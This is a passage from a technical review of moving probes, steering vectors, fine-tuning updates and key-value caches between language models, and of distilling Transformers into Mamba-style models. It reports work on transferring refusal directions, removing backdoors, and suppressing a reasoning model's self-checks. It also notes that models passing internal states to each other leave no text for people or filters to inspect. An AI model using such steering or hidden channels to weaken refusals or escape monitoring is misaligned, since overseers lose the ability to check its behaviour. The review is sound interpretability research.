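Sadeghi and Becker therefore carried the best probe for reading and the mean difference for steering. They fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of neutral text, using only the last token's activation, because the three models split text differently and only the end of a text is sure to fall on the same word. They compared each carried direction with the receiving model's own. For probes, they divided the carried probe's AUROC above 0.5 by that of the receiver's own probe. If the carried probe scores 0.90 and the receiver's own scores 0.96, the result is 0.40/0.46, or 87%.

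| Transfer | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance, and steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The probe did better than the steering vector in 11 of 12 transfers. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question at all, probes kept 89% to 96% and steering vectors 30% to 79%.

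The count of 11 overstates the evidence for a real difference. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined strong sharing as a result of 80% or more and weak sharing as one below 50%. By those definitions, nine of the twelve transfers are inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure falls between those thresholds. The transfers also aren't independent, since a peculiarity of one model affects eight of them.

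The two percentages also measure different things. AUROC can't exceed 1, so near the top of the scale it falls only slightly when a probe separates the two groups less well. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of that separation, its AUROC falls to about 0.90, so it appears to keep 84% of its performance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation directly, the carried probes kept 65% to 79%, and they beat steering in nine transfers instead of 11.

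Steering vectors worked better with the steering rule than with the probe rule in all twelve transfers. When the researchers used the steering rule to map probes into Gemma, the probes kept at most 17% of their performance. Gemma's steering vectors had almost no effect in the other two models when mapped with the probe rule.

A carried vector can also work without resembling the receiving model's own vector. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's mean difference or pointed slightly away from it, but had 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, and the carried vectors lacked those components.

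### Which texts the map has seen

The maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the reviews and answers. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this possibility on a larger scale, using 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and varying the texts used to fit the map. They carried over a direction that makes a model refuse requests, one that picks out correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and a sentiment probe. For the first two, the table gives the average share of the effect of the receiver's own direction that the carried direction reproduced. For sentiment, it gives the carried probe's accuracy, compared with an average of 89.5% for the receivers' own probes.

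| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, ARC | Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same plus unlabeled task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the data used to fit the map raised the recovered effect to 102%, while random directions recovered at most 1%. Once the map was fitted with these prompts, transfers worked equally well within and between model families. The direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% of the effect in Llama-3.1-70B.

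The fitted map depends on which neutral texts are used. In the two-axis example, if the texts vary along the first axis but not the second, they provide no data about the second axis, so the penalty sets that part of the map to zero. The fitted map is then close to diag(2, 0) instead of diag(2, 0.5), and the steering vector (1, 1) becomes about (2, 0). More generally, ridge regression learns a fraction s/(s + β) of the true map along an axis, where s is the sum of the squared deviations of the texts along that axis. With β = 10, it learns 90% when s is 90 and 9% when s is about 1.

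Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score for a direction δ:

c = ‖Sδ‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + βI)⁻¹XᵀX

where the rows of X are model A's activations on the fitting texts, with their average subtracted. In the example, half of (1, 1) disappears and c is about 0.71. The score needs no labels from the receiving model, and it predicted the results fairly well. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The relationship is proved only for models whose activations really are related linearly on the texts in question.

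Coverage depends on the form of the text as well as its subject. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, a science test, but the map fitted on them recovered only 16% of the benefit on ARC. The direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, while the map was fitted on questions alone.

Given these results, some of the steering loss that Sadeghi and Becker measured probably came from fitting the maps on neutral text. Repeating their comparison with reviews and answers included in the fitting texts would show how much.

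Transfer isn't always useful, even when it works. A refusal direction computed directly in the receiving model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%. Transfer is more useful for the sentiment and correctness directions, because computing them requires labeled examples. A sentiment probe transferred using 10 unlabeled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the receiving model from 10 labeled reviews.

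Armstrong and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B as a receiver for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts and its own refusal direction had little effect. That is sensible for comparing two directions, but it means every receiver in the refusal test already had the behavior, so the carried direction elicited an existing behavior rather than adding a new one.

A map can also match activations well and still have no effect on behavior. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) transferred whole activations through a small trained network instead of a linear map. In three pairs of Transformers, the mapped activation was closest to the correct one of 20 candidates in 45% to 50% of cases. Inserting it during text generation shifted the output toward the right question in only one pair, where this happened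 in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none for the control. The test was small, and generation adds noise that the matching test lacks.

### Transfers within one family

Much of the earlier work moved vectors between closely related models. Bello and colleagues, in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), transferred steering vectors from smaller to larger models of the same family, which share a tokenizer. Their formula applies the full affine map to the steering vector, including the offset, although the offset should cancel because a steering vector is a displacement. Chen and colleagues also worked within families, and transferred sparse autoencoders as well as probes and steering vectors.

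In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors between models of different sizes and across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some of the vectors control refusal, and others remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the models had up to 3 billion parameters and the maps were specific to each task. Given the coverage results, fitting a separate map for each task probably helped. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in an ACL paper on linear maps between models' concepts, also transferred steering vectors through a map fitted by least squares.

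In *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a direction from Qwen3-1.7B works in Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest receiving model so far. The direction makes a reasoning model check its work less often. To find it, Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder on the small model and applied it at 35 points in one solution, each just before a paragraph that began with a word such as "Wait". The verbalizer's description of each activation ended with a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution continues, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and averaged the differences. During generation, VERS needs only this vector, which it adds at paragraph breaks.

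Vitenko used affine maps fitted on shared text to carry the vector to larger models, and tuned the steering strength for each model. The table shows the results on 400 questions from the MATH benchmark and on 128 harder competition problems.

| Qwen3 model | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Accuracy change, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
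| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B-A22B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the shortening comes from the direction of the transferred vector. A mean-difference vector computed inside the larger model shortened answers less than the transferred vector did, by 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B model. We can learn little about the larger models from the small accuracy losses on MATH, because these models answered at least 97.8% of the questions correctly without the vector. The losses on competition problems suggest that the vector suppresses useful checks along with useless ones.

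The autoencoder transferred less well than the vector. Vitenko mapped activations from the 8B and 30B models into the small model's space, had its verbalizer describe them, rebuilt them from the descriptions and mapped them back. This recovered 33% and 39% of the variance, compared with 63% for the small model's own activations. Mapping the activations there and back without turning them into text recovered 58% and 69%. The descriptions also reflected the input text more than the model reading it. When the two models differed in how likely they were to start a check, the descriptions differed in the same direction only slightly more often than chance, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.19.

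The map has to preserve only one direction for a steering vector to work, but most of the activation for the verbalizer to work. This may be why a map that loses a third of the variance is good enough for the steering vector but not for the verbalizer.

### A rotation between language and vision models

An affine map can stretch and skew a space, so a successful transfer leaves open how similar the two spaces were at the start. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* restricts the map to a rotation. The paper uses the Jacobian lens, which gives each word a vector at a chosen layer, and fits the rotation on words that both models have as single tokens. If the rows of X and Y are the two models' vectors for the same words, with the average subtracted, the best rotation is

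R = UVᵀ, where UDVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX

Restricting the map to a rotation also lets the same rule apply to probes and steering vectors, which would need different rules under a general linear map. This helps because a lens vector measures how a change in the activation affects a word's score, so it behaves like a probe under a change of axes, but the experiment uses it as a steering vector.

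The paper fitted rotations on 6,000 words for 56 pairs of language models from different families, then tested steering with 300 words not used in the fitting. Steering a model toward "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so the researchers scored each transfer by comparing how about 2,500 other words shifted under the carried vector and under the receiver's own. In late layers, the rank correlation between these shifts was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best unrestricted linear map. The paper's headline figure, 92%, is the ratio of these two correlations. It compares the rotation with the linear map and doesn't measure how strong a carried vector is relative to the receiver's own.

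Rotations also carried word vectors from language models into models that process images. In one test, researchers gave Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, two photos of dogs side by side. They subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for a new object and added the result to one half of the image. Across many such pairs of objects, the model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests on average, compared with 100% when the researchers used the model's own vectors. In the image generator SDXL, carried vectors changed the drawn object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors.

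Both of these models learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match, so the researchers also tested 19 image classifiers trained without text. In all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, vectors transferred in either direction moved the scores the right way, but with only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. About two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related classes. Image models trained without any labels or text showed no such alignment, so it may depend on training a model to name things.

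This supports part of the Platonic representation hypothesis, but the 20% to 23% figure shows how much is missing when two models have no text in common.

### Transfers between architectures

The image classifiers and most of the language models above are Transformers, but Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid, so eight of Sadeghi and Becker's twelve transfers go between a Transformer and a hybrid. Those eight kept an average of 88% of probe performance and 69% of the steering effect, while the four between Llama and Gemma kept 89% and 62%. There is no sign here that transfers work less well across architectures, but the sample of models is too small to rule it out.

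Unlike a hybrid, Falcon-Mamba-7B is a pure state-space model with no attention. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) carried refusal directions into it from a Transformer, either Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. They ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models and fitted a rotation between their activations. They used the output that a layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the stream itself, because directions measured in that output controlled refusal more reliably.

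A probe for harmful prompts carried over to Falcon-Mamba did as well as Falcon-Mamba's own. Bosco and Srinivasan left out one category of harm at a time and tested on it, and both probes averaged an AUROC of 0.95. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.33. The carried refusal direction influenced Falcon-Mamba's refusals about as much as the model's own direction did, while random directions sent through the map had almost no effect. Transfers from Falcon-Mamba to the Transformers also worked.

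They repeated the test on two other architectures. The effect was less specific in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, where random directions also changed behavior considerably. It was strong in the Mamba layers of Zamba2, a hybrid model, and weak in the attention layers.

The Falcon-Mamba result is a transfer across architectures in the strong sense, but the choice of fitting texts makes it less surprising. The largest difference among those prompts is probably whether they are harmful, so even a rotation would tend to line up that contrast. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps without examples of the concept they transferred. Fitting the rotation on neutral text would be a harder test, and would show whether the two architectures represent more than this one distinction in similar ways.

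The carried probe is useful when labeled examples are scarce. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it detected 74.2% of harmful prompts of a kind missing from the labeled examples, while a probe trained in Falcon-Mamba on the same few labels detected 62.8%.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) reports that applying a refusal direction from the diffusion model LLaDA to Llama 3 8B produced no measurable change. The paper concludes that such directions depend on the architecture, but the experiment copied the vector without fitting a map between the two models. An unmapped vector should be expected to fail between almost any two separately trained models, even two Transformers, so the missing map is a simpler explanation than architecture.

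## Carrying a reasoning skill or a fine-tuning update between models

The vectors in the previous section mostly control simple behaviors, such as refusing a request. Solving a mathematics problem takes many steps, and a model can go wrong at any of them. Even so, several recent papers report moving mathematical reasoning, the effect of fine-tuning, or one model's representation of a prompt into another model. In each case, if the receiving model could already have done the task with a better prompt or several attempts, the transfer brought out an existing ability rather than adding a new one.

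### A direction for step-by-step reasoning

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a skill corresponds to a direction in a small subspace of a model's activations, and that a linear map can transfer this direction to another model. The paper's method, UNLOCK, needs two versions of a source model, one that shows the skill and one that doesn't. These can be the same model with two different prompts, or a base model (trained only to predict text) and its post-trained version (which has learned to follow instructions and solve problems).

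Both versions read the same questions. For question qᵢ, the researchers subtract the activations at the final token:

vᵢ = h_with(qᵢ) − h_without(qᵢ)

At each layer, the direction v is the average of these differences or the axis along which they vary most.

To fit the map, they run n questions through the source and the target and store the activations as the rows of X_S and X_T. There are usually far fewer questions than dimensions, so a full matrix would overfit. They therefore keep only the k main directions of each model's activations, the columns of V_S and V_T, and fit a small k × k matrix:

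W = (X_S V_S)†(X_T V_T)

where † is the pseudoinverse. The direction for the target is V_T Wᵀ V_Sᵀ v. This reduces the source's direction to k numbers, converts them, and expands the result to the target's width.

While the target writes its answer, UNLOCK tilts the activation at every layer toward the new direction and then restores its original length. With α as the strength,

u = h/‖h‖ + α v/‖v‖, h′ = ‖h‖ u/‖u‖

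If h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 0.1, then u = (0.7, 0.8) and h′ is about (3.29, 3.76). The activation turns by about four degrees.

The researchers call the method label-free, but they chose k, n and α by comparing many combinations on held-out questions, which requires knowing the correct answers. The best k ranged from 1 to 1,024 depending on the models and the test. This range is weak support for the idea that a skill lies in a small subspace, although the differences vᵢ varied along only about 4 to 12 main directions.

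The skill in the first experiment was step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that base models solved when asked for just the answer, when told to think step by step, and when asked for just the answer with the carried vector added.

| Target | Source of the vector | Answer only | Step-by-step prompt | Answer only, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 9.2 | 64.4 | 56.0 |
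| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-1B | 10.0 | 53.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 3.0 | 66.6 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen1.5-14B | 3.0 | 66.6 | 60.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 5.8 | 13.3 | 9.5 |

The vector helped every model, but in five of the six rows a one-line prompt helped more. On the harder MATH benchmark, the vector raised Qwen1.5-7B from 8.0% to 20.1%, and the prompt raised it to 17.9%. These models could already reason step by step, so the vector brought out a skill they had. The Gemma-2-2B result supports this, because neither the vector nor the prompt helped that model much, although its post-trained version solves 60.3% of the problems. A bad map could explain the vector's weak result but not the prompt's, since the prompt doesn't use a map.

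### Mathematical reasoning beyond the prompt

The second experiment is harder to explain as prompting, because the researchers gave every model the step-by-step prompt. They took the direction from the difference between a base model and its post-trained version. A direction from Qwen3-4B raised the base Qwen3-14B's score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam problems, from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained Qwen3-14B scored 67.8%, so adding the direction seems to work better than post-training.

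But 67.8% is probably too low a baseline. The post-trained Qwen3-4B, which supplied the direction, scored 75.6%, well above the post-trained 14B model. The 14B model also did worse than its own base version on another benchmark, Minerva Math (27.9% against 34.7%). The tests left out the chat format that post-trained models expect and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and either could have lowered their scores. Someone who already has the post-trained 4B model would do better on AGIEval Math by using it directly.

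The 10-point gain was also the largest on AGIEval Math. In the same setting, Qwen3-8B rose from 53.6% to 57.6%, Ministral-3-8B from 50.7% to 54.0%, and Gemma-3-12B from 33.1% to 33.7%, although the post-trained Gemma scored 76.7%. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that success depends on what the target model learned in pretraining, and that the vector can amplify weak abilities but can't add missing ones.

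With the vector, answers were more likely to open with a few stock phrases such as "To solve the", and wrong answers contained less repetition. The researchers interpret this as sharpening, meaning that the vector makes the model more likely to use good reasoning it could already produce. If they are right, drawing several answers from the unmodified base model and taking the most common one should recover much of the gain. They didn't test this, because they took only one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next token. They also didn't test a prompt that starts the answer with "To solve the". The experiment therefore shows that the vector can beat one particular prompt, but not that the target model gained a new skill.

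### Blending in a teacher's activation

UNLOCK adds the same direction for every question. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) instead translate a teacher model's activation for each question, and that activation could in principle carry the answer itself. They paired each of five teachers (7 to 70 billion parameters) with each of four students (1 to 3.8 billion), for 20 pairs in total.

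For each pair they fitted an affine map between the two models' activations at the last token of a question. As the student wrote its answer, they mixed the translated activation ĥ, scaled to unit length, into its own activation h:

h′ = (1 − α)h + α‖h‖ĥ

At α = 1, the teacher's activation replaces the student's completely. They tried eight values of α from 0.25 to 10, at 16 combinations of teacher and student layers.

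The maps explained about 50% of the variance in the student's activations (R² = 0.50) on TruthfulQA, which tests verbal reasoning about common misconceptions, and about 40% on GSM8K. With both layers fixed at three-quarters of the models' depth, they explained 34% and 26%.

The researchers measured the effect on behavior using questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not. The blended activation corrected 14.0% to 50.0% of these on TruthfulQA and 8.5% to 43.3% on GSM8K, averaging about 25% on both. The map's fit did not predict how many answers it corrected (r = −0.07).

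These correction rates are hard to interpret. Each is the best of 128 settings, chosen on the same questions used to measure it. The student had failed all of them, so any change could only help, and the rates don't count correct answers that the intervention would have spoiled. The experiment also has no control in which the student receives the teacher's activation for a different question. A small disturbance can change a model's answers, and some of the new answers will be right by luck.

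The results on GSM8K do not rule out this explanation. The smallest value of α, 0.25, worked best in 99.4% of configurations, and students corrected nothing at 0.8 or above, including when their activations were replaced completely. Students also had only 100 tokens per problem, which is short for a solution with several steps, so some may have failed only because they ran out of tokens. A longer limit and several attempts per problem would show how many of the corrected problems the students could already solve.

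Maps fitted on one subject failed on the other. The average R² was −3.83 when the researchers used TruthfulQA maps on GSM8K, and −1.73 in the other direction. A negative R² means the map predicts worse than guessing the average activation. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate, perpendicular subspaces.

A simpler explanation is that the maps were never fitted on the other kind of text. A map can capture all the structure in a student's activations and still have a negative R² if its predictions are offset. For example, if the activations on GSM8K have a variance of 1 and the map follows every variation but is always too low by 2, the squared error is 4 and R² is 1 − 4 = −3. The coverage results in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* showed the same weakness, since a map fitted only on school mathematics carried almost none of a refusal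 direction's effect. Fitting one map on both subjects would be a better test. If it worked on both, there would be little reason to think the subspaces are incompatible.

### Moving the effect of fine-tuning

A task vector, τ, is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. It can't be added to a model whose weight matrices have different sizes, and adding it achieves little even when the sizes match. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one image model's task vectors directly to a separately trained model of the same design raised average accuracy only from 60.3% to 60.6%.

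Their method, THESEUS, tries to reproduce what the update does to a layer's activations. They run the same unlabeled inputs through the source model A and the target model B. For one layer, let the rows of H_A and H_B be the activations that enter it in each model. Then

H_AᵀH_B = UΣVᵀ, T_in = UVᵀ

This singular value decomposition gives the best-fitting rotation, T_in, just as it did for the word vectors in the previous section. Finding that rotation is called the Procrustes problem. If B is wider, the rotation places A's space inside B's larger one. A second rotation, T_out, does the same for the activations that leave the layer. The update for B is

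τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in

This translates B's input into A's space, applies A's update, and translates the result back. Suppose A has two axes, the first corresponding to B's third axis and the second to B's first. An update that reads A's first axis and writes to its second then becomes one that reads B's third axis and writes to its first, without using B's second axis.

A least-squares map could be used instead of a rotation, but when fitted to few inputs it can greatly magnify directions that the data barely constrain. A rotation preserves lengths, so the update stays the same size in a model at least as wide as the source.

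The rotation's success doesn't necessarily contradict *Thinking in Different Spaces*, in which rotations predicted student activations worse than the average did (R² of −0.56 and −1.29). A rotation can't shrink uncertain predictions, so its R² can be negative because the predictions are the wrong size, even when their direction is useful. For example, if two variables with the same variance have a correlation of 0.3, using one unchanged to predict the other gives an R² of −0.4, while the best scaled prediction gives 0.09.

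The main test moved updates from a CLIP image model to a wider one trained on different data. CLIP models classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. The table shows the wider model's average accuracy on eight image datasets and the number of 32-image batches used to fit the maps.

| Update added to the wider model | Batches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.8% |
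| Source update padded with zeros | – | 58.5% |
| Random update sent through the rotations | 5 | 58.9% |
| Source update, least-squares map | 5 | 56.8% |
| Source update, least-squares map with a penalty | 5 | 60.3% |
| Source update, THESEUS | 5 | 66.6% |
| Source update, THESEUS | 50 | 69.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the wider model | – | 90.4% |

The control, a random update put through the same rotations, had almost no effect, so the improvement comes from the content of the source model's update. THESEUS recovered about a third of the gain from fine-tuning. It needs no gradients, but the researchers used labeled validation data to choose how strongly to add the update.

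They also moved updates from a 12-layer image model to a wider, 24-layer one. To match the depth, they inserted an extra block after each of the source's blocks, with weights averaged from the blocks on either side. The stretched source scored only 8.5%, but the update computed from the stretched models still raised the target's score from 73.6% to 80.2%, compared with 94.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

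For language, Rinaldi and colleagues moved updates from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, then froze T5-Large's encoder and trained a simple classifier on its activations. Such a classifier can extract information that the model contains but doesn't use, which helps show what T5-Large already had. Trained on 20 batches of labeled sentence pairs, the classifier averaged 57.9% without the update and 79.9% with it. With 100 batches, the scores were 81.9% and 85.8%. The unmodified encoder with 100 batches did slightly better than the updated one with 20, so much of what the task required was already in T5-Large's activations, and the update made it easier to extract. The gains were modest when the researchers reused T5-3B's classifier instead of training a new one.

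The image tests separate the two possibilities less clearly, because the researchers didn't try better class descriptions (CLIP's equivalent of a better prompt) or train a classifier on the unmodified model's activations. Either way, the update speeds up later fine-tuning. A model that started with it performed as well after 50 steps as the ordinary model did after 150.

All these models are Transformers. THESEUS pairs each source layer with a target layer that has the same role, but Mamba has no layer with the same role as a Transformer's MLP.

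### Passing a cache instead of text

Language models that work together normally exchange text, but researchers have tried passing internal states directly instead. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) covers 18 such methods and sorts them by whether they send embeddings, hidden states or the key-value cache. The cache stores attention's keys and values for every token so far, so a model that receives it can continue as if it had read the text.

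Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, have both models read the same question. A trained network, the fuser F, then adjusts the receiver's cache C using the sender's cache S:

C′ = C + g·F(C, S)

For each layer, a learned gate g switches the adjustment on or off. The two language models stay frozen while the fuser trains on 500,000 general examples. In the main test, Qwen3-0.6B received caches from Qwen2.5-0.5B and answered four sets of multiple-choice questions. The average scores for the arrangements show where the improvement came from.

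| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned on the same data, without a sender | 41.5% |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| Cache from a second copy of Qwen3-0.6B | 46.4% |
| Cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |

Sending the cache scored more than five points higher than sending text, and on one of the tests it took 0.4 seconds per question instead of 1.5. But pairing the receiver with a copy of itself, which added no new knowledge, still produced 86% of the gain. Using a different model as the sender added only about 1.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the fuser, which has 478 million trained parameters, nearly as many as the receiver. The text arrangement received no comparable training, so the comparison overstates the advantage of skipping text.

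The sender's cache also could not stand in for the receiver's. When Fu and colleagues substituted a translated version of it, accuracy fell to 20.7%. The method therefore improves how the receiver itself processes the question, and training could bring out much of this ability without a second model.

The test is much cleaner when the sender is given information that the receiver has never had, because no prompt or number of attempts can then reveal the answer. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) does this with invented registries given only to the sender. It also sends the receiver caches from other tasks, to check that the receiver depends on a message's content and not just on getting a message. The teacher-activation experiment lacks this kind of control.

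Cache-to-Cache can't pass private information, because it matches up the two models' tokens for the same text. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) trains a translator for two frozen models that hold different texts. In *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) and *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), the receiver doesn't read the sender's text, even when the models come from different families. The latter tests all six directions between a Llama, a Qwen and a Ministral model. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids training by averaging two models' caches, but this works only if the caches have the same dimensions, and the paper tests it only on pairs of Qwen3 models.

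Even a perfect transfer of this kind would only supply facts for one conversation, as a pasted document does. The receiver would use those facts with the abilities it already has, so it would not gain a new skill.

A single activation seems to carry much less than a cache. In a small study by Cárdenas Piepereit, the receiver saw only the prompt "Answer:" and a mapped activation from a model that had read a question. The activation affected the output in only one pair of models, Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and only in a minority of trials. Even then, the output usually shared only a rough topic with the question and didn't answer it. An activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle, and one for a question about a bicycle's wheels led to text about how many legs animals have. For FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, the mapping picked the right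 activation out of 20 in 5% of cases, which is no better than chance.

Cárdenas Piepereit also warns that models that exchange internal states leave no text for people or filters to check. With current methods, this warning applies to models that use attention, since a pure state-space model such as Mamba has no key-value cache to send or receive.

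## Converting a Transformer into a state-space model by distillation

Researchers can also convert a whole model, rather than moving a vector or a cache between two finished models. They replace a Transformer's attention layers with state-space layers and train the resulting model, the student, to imitate the original, the teacher. This takes far less training than building a state-space model from scratch, because the student starts with most of the teacher's weights. The attention weights can also be reused in the new layers.

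### Attention without softmax is a recurrence

The softmax forces an attention head to store all the earlier keys, because no state of fixed size can reproduce its exponentials exactly for every possible query. Without it, the attention weights are plain dot products of queries and keys, and the sum can be rearranged (leaving out the scaling factor):

yₜ = Σₛ (qₜ·kₛ)vₛ = (Σₛ kₛvₛᵀ)ᵀqₜ

The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the head can build it up one token at a time and discard the keys and values. This is the linear attention from the background section, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ with output yₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ. It has the same form as Mamba's recurrence, hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ with output yₜ = Cₜhₜ, where the key corresponds to B, the value to x and the query to C, and A is 1. *The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, 2024) uses this match to initialize Mamba layers. The matrices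 that produced queries, keys and values in the Transformer now produce C, B and x, and only A and the step size Δ have to be learned from scratch.

But removing the softmax makes the head worse at retrieving one token's value. Suppose the head has read two tokens, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 10 and 20, and the query (10, 0) is meant to retrieve the first value. The scores are 10 and 6, so softmax gives the tokens weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and the head returns about 10.2. Without softmax, the state is 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (22, 16). The query (1, 0) then returns 22, of which 12 comes from the second token. A longer query doesn't help, because it multiplies both contributions by the same amount.

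Wang and colleagues therefore use the rearranged formula only as a starting point for training, and make the state larger than the formula requires. The starting point made a large difference when they trained two hybrids with the same recipe, each keeping half of its attention layers. The hybrid scored 48.0% on MMLU when its Mamba layers started from attention weights, but only 26.2%, about the same as guessing, when they started from random weights.

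### MOHAWK in three stages

In *Transformers to SSMs*, Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a more gradual method called MOHAWK. It relies on writing both attention and Mamba-2 as a mixing matrix M, whose entry in row i and column j is how much token j contributes to the output at token i. In attention, these entries are the softmax weights. In Mamba-2, they are Cᵢ(Aᵢ…Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼ, the factor that Endy and colleagues set to zero to cut the link between two tokens.

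1. Match the mixing matrices. For each layer, training minimizes ‖M_teacher(u) − M_student(u)‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. The input u comes from the teacher's previous layer. The student's convolution starts out passing its input through unchanged, so that only the matrices differ.
2. Match each layer's output. Training minimizes ‖Attention(u) − Mamba(u)‖, again with inputs from the teacher. The gate starts at 1, which leaves it fully open.
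3. Copy the remaining weights and train the whole model. The student receives the teacher's embeddings, MLPs, normalization layers and output matrix. It then learns to predict the teacher's probabilities for the next token by minimizing −Σ p_teacher(y) log p_student(y), summed over the vocabulary.

In the first two stages, each layer trains separately on the teacher's activations, so an error in one layer doesn't affect the next. In the finished student, errors carry over from one layer to the next, and the third stage corrects for this.

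Phi-Mamba is a state-space model distilled from Phi-1.5, a Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. The table compares both with models of similar size trained from scratch. The average is over six tests of common sense and language, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (teacher) | 150 billion | 64.9% | 53.4% |
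| Phi-Mamba | 3 billion | 62.6% | 50.1% |
| Mamba, from scratch | 315 billion | 59.7% | 64.9% |
| Mamba-2, from scratch | 315 billion | 59.6% | 65.7% |

Phi-Mamba has similar strengths and weaknesses to its teacher, Phi-1.5. It beats the other Mamba models on average but is about 15 points worse on LAMBADA, where Phi-1.5 is also weak. Comparing token counts makes the method look somewhat more data-efficient than it is, because the student starts with MLPs that took 150 billion tokens to train.

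Bick and colleagues also tested the third stage with and without the earlier ones, using 5 billion tokens each time. The third stage alone gave an average of 54.5%, the second and third together 62.3%, and all three 62.7%. Most of the improvement from the first two stages therefore comes from matching each layer's output, and matching the matrices adds little.

The student trained only with the second stage scored 75.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, nearly matching the teacher's 75.6%, but it scored only 18.9% on LAMBADA. General knowledge survived the change of architecture almost at once, but the ability to use the words of a passage had to be relearned.

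In another test, they froze everything they had copied and trained only the new Mamba layers. The average score was 61.4%, so the teacher's MLPs work almost unchanged in a network without attention. This fits the view that MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge, though the experiment didn't trace or edit any individual fact.

The type of recurrence matters as well. Replacing Mamba-2 with plain linear attention, with the same training, lowered the average from 59.2% to 36.4%. Mamba-2's advantage is that its state can decay by an amount that depends on the current token.

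### Converting Llama

In *Llamba*, Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025) used MOHAWK to distill Llama 3 models into a family of models, also called Llamba, that contain no attention. Their average score below covers eight tests, including MMLU.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
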